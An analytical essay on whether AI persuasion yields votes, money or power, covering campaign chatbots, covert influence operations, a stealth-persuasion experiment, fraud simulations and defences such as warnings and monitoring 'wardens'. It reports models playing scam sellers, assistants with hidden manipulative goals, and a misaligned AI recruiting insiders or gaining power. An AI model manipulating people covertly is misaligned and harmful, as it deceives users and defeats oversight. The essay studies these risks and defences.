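American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of these ads. Total political ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska*), so the identified AI ads made up less than 3% of it.

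The true share is probably higher. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), by Wesleyan researchers, identifies AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI. This method catches an obvious deepfake but can miss a script that a model wrote. Disclaimers don't help much because more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

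Even a large total would be weak evidence of the skill tested in the experiments, because in an AI-generated advertisement the campaign can choose the message and use AI only to make the pictures, and the viewer can't reply. Campaign chatbots are much closer to the experiments. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in West Virginia, says he uses them to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns load these chatbots with approved material, and the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds.

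Few voters reply to campaign chatbots. Tadepalli reports that one campaign heard back from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got replies from over 10,000, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

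A representative of a company that sells such chatbots gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), saying that 5% to 10% of people reply. But he also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both claims could be true if the company texted each person several times, or if many replies were too brief to count as conversations.

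These rates are close to the response to the paid Meta advertisement (73 of 8,253 people). The agreement is partly a coincidence, because some figures include any reply and others only longer exchanges. Still, they all suggest that only one or two people in a hundred will engage with a political chatbot that approaches them.

### From a million texts to votes

The table uses the reply rates to estimate how many votes a campaign might win by sending one text to each of a million voters, under three sets of assumptions.

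| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reply | 0.9% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Share of those who have a real conversation | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Real conversations | 900 | 2,550 | 10,000 |
| Votes won per 100 conversations | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Share of the effect left on election day | One-third | Half | All |
| Share of these people who vote | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| **Votes won** | **3** | **23** | **560** |

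The reply rates come from the Wisconsin group, the campaign that reported 1.7%, and the low end of the company's claim. The share who have a real conversation comes from the campaign's range of 10% to 20%. The cautious figure for votes won is the rise in planned votes for Harris after people talked to the model arguing for her, and the generous figure is the equivalent rise for Pierre Poilievre in Canada. One-third is the share of the American effect that Lin and colleagues thought had lasted. The other figures are invented.

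Even the generous case yields only 560 votes. That could decide a very close race (George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000), but most races aren't that close. If each text cost three cents, also an invented figure, the campaign would pay $30,000, or about $54 per vote in the generous case, $1,300 in the middle one and $10,000 in the cautious one.

The example could still overstate the effect. People who reply to a campaign may already plan to vote for its candidate, and those who chat with a political bot for an hour may be more interested in testing it than in choosing a candidate.

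It could also miss the most important effect, since it assumes that people who don't reply are unaffected. In the middle case, 983,000 people don't reply. If reading the text won over one in 10,000 of them, that would add 98 votes, four times as many as the conversations, and the AI's skill in conversation would have contributed nothing to those votes.

Campaigns could avoid low reply rates if voters came to them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. These people want an answer, so nobody has to buy their attention. But a campaign doesn't control the chatbot and can only try to influence the chatbot's sources. Chen, Kalla and Le worry more about someone gaining control of a model that many people already rely on for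 political advice.

### What the election results can show

Tadepalli argues that the 2026 results show no sign of AI persuasion. Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, so if the advertisements had worked, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Campaigns also acknowledged that the advertisements hadn't worked very well.

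The results are evidence against a very large effect. If AI advertisements had moved most voters by 10 points, Republicans would probably not have fallen short of their polls. But an effect that large was unlikely anyway, because AI advertisements made up less than 3% of all advertising.

A rough calculation shows how small a realistic effect might be. If every $100 of advertising wins one vote, as Chen and colleagues estimate, and AI makes advertisements 10% more effective, then spending $187 million would win 1.87 million votes without AI and another 187,000 with it. If 110 million people voted, those extra votes would be about 0.2% of the total, which a four-point polling error could easily hide.

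Comparing many races wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose AI advertisements shifted the result by δ = 0.2 points wherever they ran, and polling errors varied between races with a standard deviation of σ = 4 points. The number of races needed for an 80% chance of detecting the shift is roughly:

(2.8 × σ / δ)² = (2.8 × 4 / 0.2)² ≈ 3,100

The House of Representatives has only 435 seats, and pollsters survey few of the races closely. Polling errors also tend to go in the same direction across races, which makes the real problem harder than this formula suggests.

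The timing of the polls also weakens the inference. The Wesleyan researchers had identified almost $80 million in spending on AI advertisements by early September. The October polls would already reflect any effect of those advertisements, so it wouldn't appear as a polling error.

The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Parsi and the group supporting Taylor were on the Democratic side, and they used chatbots, the form of AI persuasion that works best in experiments. Democrats did better than their polls, as they should have if chatbots had won many votes. But many other things could have caused the polling error, so this is no evidence that the chatbots worked. The argument about Republican advertisements has the same weakness.

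The reply rates are therefore better evidence than the election results. They show directly that few people talked to the chatbots, which limits how many votes the conversations could have won. A randomised trial could measure the effect better, but not if the effect were as small as in the middle case above. If a campaign took a million voters and texted half of them at random, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 500 votes between the halves.

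### Covert influence operations

Unlike campaigns, which usually say whom they support, covert influence operations hide who is behind them, for example by running fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in May 2024, described five, linked to Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, as Tadepalli notes.

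Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, designed the scale in 2020 to measure how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
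| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence |

A score of 2 can mean that an operation posted the same material on several websites without attracting a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli concludes that even the most motivated and unscrupulous attempts at AI persuasion have failed.

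The evidence supports only the conclusion that the operations OpenAI caught in 2024 found almost no audience. OpenAI can only investigate people who use its own models, so it can't see an operation that runs an open model on its own computers. Careful operations are also harder to catch. And the models of 2024 were much less persuasive than those of 2026.

The scale also measures spread rather than persuasion. The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit changed some people's minds, but would probably have scored 1 because they were active in a single forum. An operation that wins over a few hundred people in private messages might score no higher.

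In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts for several clients. The service used Claude to decide when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. None of the content went viral, but the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. The operator seemed to want long-term relationships with users more than a large audience. Anthropic didn't measure whether any of those users changed their views.

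In a more recent case involving lobbying, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account repeating a slogan has ever changed anyone's mind. That may be true of the people who read these posts, but nobody has measured whether the posts changed their minds. Fake accounts could also influence politicians, who may mistake hundreds of them for real voters and change position without finding any of their arguments persuasive.

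## Whether persuasive skill turns into money or power

Few voters reply to campaign chatbots, which suggests that attention limits an AI persuader more than skill does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared stealth persuasion with direct persuasion within one group of people. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for three months. After a month of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (UBI, a regular payment to everyone), but only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

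The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly 1 point, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up UBI. It did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was meant to persuade. After five weeks, two-thirds of them had heard nothing about UBI, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never heard about it.

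But the rarity of persuasive conversations explains the smaller part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on each person reached was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the direct conversation's effect. Failing to reach everyone therefore accounts for a factor of two, and other causes account for a factor of five. Length is the obvious candidate, since the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about UBI in a hidden conversation and 212 in the direct one. Some of the effect had probably also faded before the final survey.

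Arguing harder would have made the chatbot easier to catch. Even with its restrained instructions, participants rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it after the study. (A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues didn't try.)

### The cases side by side

| Whom the AI tried to persuade | Was attention paid for? | What it asked | Cost to the person | How long the effect lasted | Did AI beat humans? |
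|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy believers | Yes | Doubt the theory | None | At least two months | No comparison |
| Quiz takers | Yes | Choose an answer | A chance of £10 | Not tested | Yes, mainly with false answers |
| British adults, on policies | Yes | Agree with a policy | None | About 15% left after five to ten months | Yes, including champion debaters |
| British adults, for a charity | Yes | Give part of a bonus | Up to £1 | Not detectable after about four and a half months | Yes, professional fundraisers |
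| British adults, on petitions | Yes | Sign with name and email | Email updates | Not tested | No direct comparison |
| American voters, on Trump and Harris | Yes | Change preference | None | A third or less left after a month | No comparison |
| WhatsApp users, for a week | The study required it | Install a free app | Very little | Not tested | Yes, but with 22 participants |
| Chatbot users, on UBI | Yes, but not for UBI | Change their view | None | Barely any effect to begin with | No comparison |
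| Reddit users | No, but they had asked for arguments | Concede a point | None | Not tested | Yes |
| German university employees | No | Click a link | None in the test | Not relevant | No, a human expert beat open models |
| Voters texted by campaigns | No | Reply, then vote | Time | Not tested | No comparison |
| A software maintainer | No | Accept malicious code | The project's security | The attempt failed | No comparison |

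AI beat humans only when people had agreed to a conversation or asked for arguments, and only when it asked them for no more than £1. Nobody has compared the two at higher stakes, so we don't know which would win. The laboratory results are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would persuade strangers who haven't agreed to listen, or persuade anyone to make a serious sacrifice.

### What the sceptics argue

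Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The UBI experiment supports the point about attention, but the evidence on existing views is more mixed. In the contest with expert persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans. But an issue like the Parthenon Marbles is central to few people's identity. Models had far less influence on preferences between Trump and Harris than on a ballot question about psychedelic drugs. Existing views therefore seem to be a serious obstacle to persuasion in a presidential race, but much less of one for a fraudster pitching an investment the target has never heard of.

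Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. This is a good reason to doubt that a 10-point effect would survive outside the laboratory. It is a weaker explanation of why AI beat the humans, who had the same willing audience. However, doorstep canvassers also have to keep strangers listening, which the experiments didn't require. If much of their skill lies in this, the easy setting favoured the AI. The phishing trial at the German university came closest to testing who is better at winning a stranger's attention, and the human did better.

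In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (October 2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's persuasive skill in the laboratory is between that of professionals and the best humans. Linch puts its skill in the real world lower, between that of the median person and the median professional, and favours this estimate overall because it gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of impact than to the experiments. One reason for the lower estimate is that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for white-collar work, far more slowly than software engineers have.

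Slow adoption is decent evidence, because a company can count its sales and would profit from replacing its sales staff with something better. But the models that beat the experts are recent, and much selling happens by phone or in person. Companies also worry about their reputation and the law, which matter less to criminals, so slow adoption is better evidence about honest business than about fraud.

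In the same article, Linch argues that AI could soon be better than the best human politicians and diplomats, and that this could help an AI take power. Linch and Tadepalli disagree mostly about how long the present gap between laboratory results and real-world effects will last, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

### Votes

Political scientists found a similar gap before chatbots existed. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election. If human canvassers change almost no votes on average, an AI twice as persuasive may also change almost none.

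An average effect of zero can hide exceptions. Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to the trade unions, ran experiments early in its campaigns to find out which voters could be persuaded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. This trial and error takes a great many conversations, which AI could make much cheaper, though voters would still have to reply.

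The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think, which could explain such small effects. In his view, people compare a message with what they already believe, ask whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and mostly keep their own view when in doubt. The quiz fits this account, because people who had resisted one of Claude's false arguments became less likely to follow Claude later.

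Other results fit Mercier's argument less well. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). People may readily distrust a source with an obvious motive but miss a wrong statistic from one that seems neutral. If so, they would be more vulnerable to an assistant they use every day than to a campaign's chatbot.

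Hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI assistants each week, so anyone who controlled one wouldn't have to pay to reach an audience. This is less of an advantage in politics, because few conversations are about elections. According to Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, quoted by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. A hidden instruction could still decide a close race, because even a tiny effect adds up over that many users. But an outsider could detect it by asking the chatbot the same questions before and after the instruction was added.

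### Fraud

Averages matter much less in fraud. Gallup's figures imply at least 150 scam attempts per American adult per year, and about 5.8% of adults lost money. At most about one attempt in 2,600 succeeds, yet the losses run to tens of billions of dollars. Fraud can stay profitable even if Mercier is right about nearly everyone, as long as each attempt costs very little.

AI's low cost is therefore the best argument for expecting larger gains from fraud. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten widely available models play a dishonest seller in 1,200 simulated marketplace conversations. Eight played the part in almost every conversation, without any special technique to bypass their safeguards. The buyer paid in 61% of conversations, and each payment cost about 2.5 cents to obtain.

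The buyers were also language models, so the 61% doesn't measure how many people would pay. The cost is more informative, because even if people paid only a hundredth as often as the models did, each payment would cost $2.50 in model fees. Finding the buyers and moving the money would cost much more.

Several experiments on AI persuasion have allowed lying, but ethics committees rule out taking someone's savings, threatening them, or pretending to be their daughter. A common objection is that the laboratory evidence therefore understates the danger, and Linch reports that practitioners see ethical limits as one reason why experiments don't bring out a model's full ability. The objection is partly right, because the forbidden methods could matter far more than a made-up statistic. However, they also help human criminals, so allowing them would increase the harm without necessarily increasing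 AI's lead.

The point about existing attention is stronger here than in politics, because people do ask chatbots about their own affairs. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial in which up to 79% of 6,474 participants followed a chatbot's advice about their health, career or relationships after a 20-minute conversation, though some would have done the same thing anyway. Getting attention is the persuader's hardest problem, and someone who asks for advice is already listening. A dishonest company with a popular assistant, or a misaligned model that people already rely on, would have that advantage, but an ordinary fraudster would first have to attract people to a fake assistant.

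### A few well-placed people

A thief or recruiter may need to persuade only one or two people. The Arup fraudsters needed to fool only one employee, and the Binance hackers got in through two engineers. An average effect of zero across an electorate is irrelevant to whether such a plan works. An AI agent can also spend weeks on each target.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI could influence a person's close allies and social media, as well as the person directly, until it shaped nearly everything the person saw. No scammer today has that kind of access. But people in a company that relies on AI agents read the agents' messages all day, so an agent inside the company would already have their attention.

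Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could be superhuman at spotting such deals, even if it never deceived anyone. This is plausible for lobbying or for recruiting to a legitimate cause. It is less convincing for crime, where an insider risks prison and the AI needs enough money to make the risk worthwhile. The Binance hackers avoided that expense by offering a fake job.

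Approaching insiders also carries a risk that mass fraud largely avoids, because one report can warn the whole organisation. Suppose an agent approaches employees one at a time. Each has a chance p of cooperating and a chance r of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. If a single report ends the attempt and there are plenty of employees to try:

chance of success = p / (p + r)

With p at 2% and r at 10%, both invented, the agent succeeds 17% of the time. Approaching ten times as many people wouldn't help, because a report would almost certainly come first. Doubling p to 4% raises the chance to 29%. Persuasive skill therefore matters more here than cheap conversation does, which is the reverse of mass fraud. (The formula may be too reassuring, since the Binance hackers carried on after the company caught their first attempt.)

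The evidence is also thinnest here. No experiment has compared how well AIs and humans persuade employees to break a serious rule, and the experiments on petitions and £1 donations are a poor substitute.

### Warnings during the conversation

The easiest defence is a notice before the conversation starts. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. The notice cut the change in political views by 48%, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. In one of the two experiments, they also told some people which way the model would argue, but this made no detectable difference. Warnings may therefore not need to be as specific as the earlier British experiment suggested, though the comparison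 was imprecise.

A second AI, or "warden", can also watch the conversation and advise the person privately. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people who made decisions with an AI's help, such as which investment fund to choose or whether to let a coding agent see their files. An assistant with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. In the investment scenario, the drop was 45 percentage points.

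The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator it was watching. In simulations with models in place of people, the weakest wardens cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and the strongest cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging because the defender often won't have the better model.

The warden's main drawback is false alarms. When the assistant was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the researchers considered right. If 1% of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. It would be worthwhile only if a bad decision did about 24 times as much harm as spoiling a good one. That is easily true when someone could lose their savings, but probably not when they might choose a slightly worse laptop. A warden therefore makes more sense just before a large payment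 than in every chat.

Two other experiments tested how to present a warning:

- Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a manipulative model for advice. Labels that named its tactics and hidden motives cut the average shift in belief from 15.3 points to 3.3. But the labels came from the manipulator's own plan, which no fraudster would hand over. A classifier that saw only the conversation hardly agreed with human judges at all.
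- Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared four designs with 150 people. Only a simple alert at the moment of manipulation clearly helped, reducing the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people type a response to the alert didn't improve on this, though the groups were too small to rank the designs. Four in five participants never flagged any manipulation themselves, so a warning can apparently help people who don't recognise what is happening.

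Warnings have been tested less under conditions that resemble a real scam. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), AI warnings raised suspicion during simulated scam calls, but the researchers had told participants in advance that a call might be fraudulent. None of these experiments tested a warning about a partner someone had trusted for weeks. A romance scammer could also tell the victim to ignore the warning, or move the conversation to an app without warnings.

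Organisations can rely on rules that work even when someone has been fooled. If two people must approve every large transfer, and each has an independent 4% chance of being fooled, the chance that both are is 0.16%. This rule protects only against persuasion, though. The Binance hackers took over two developers' systems without persuading either of them.
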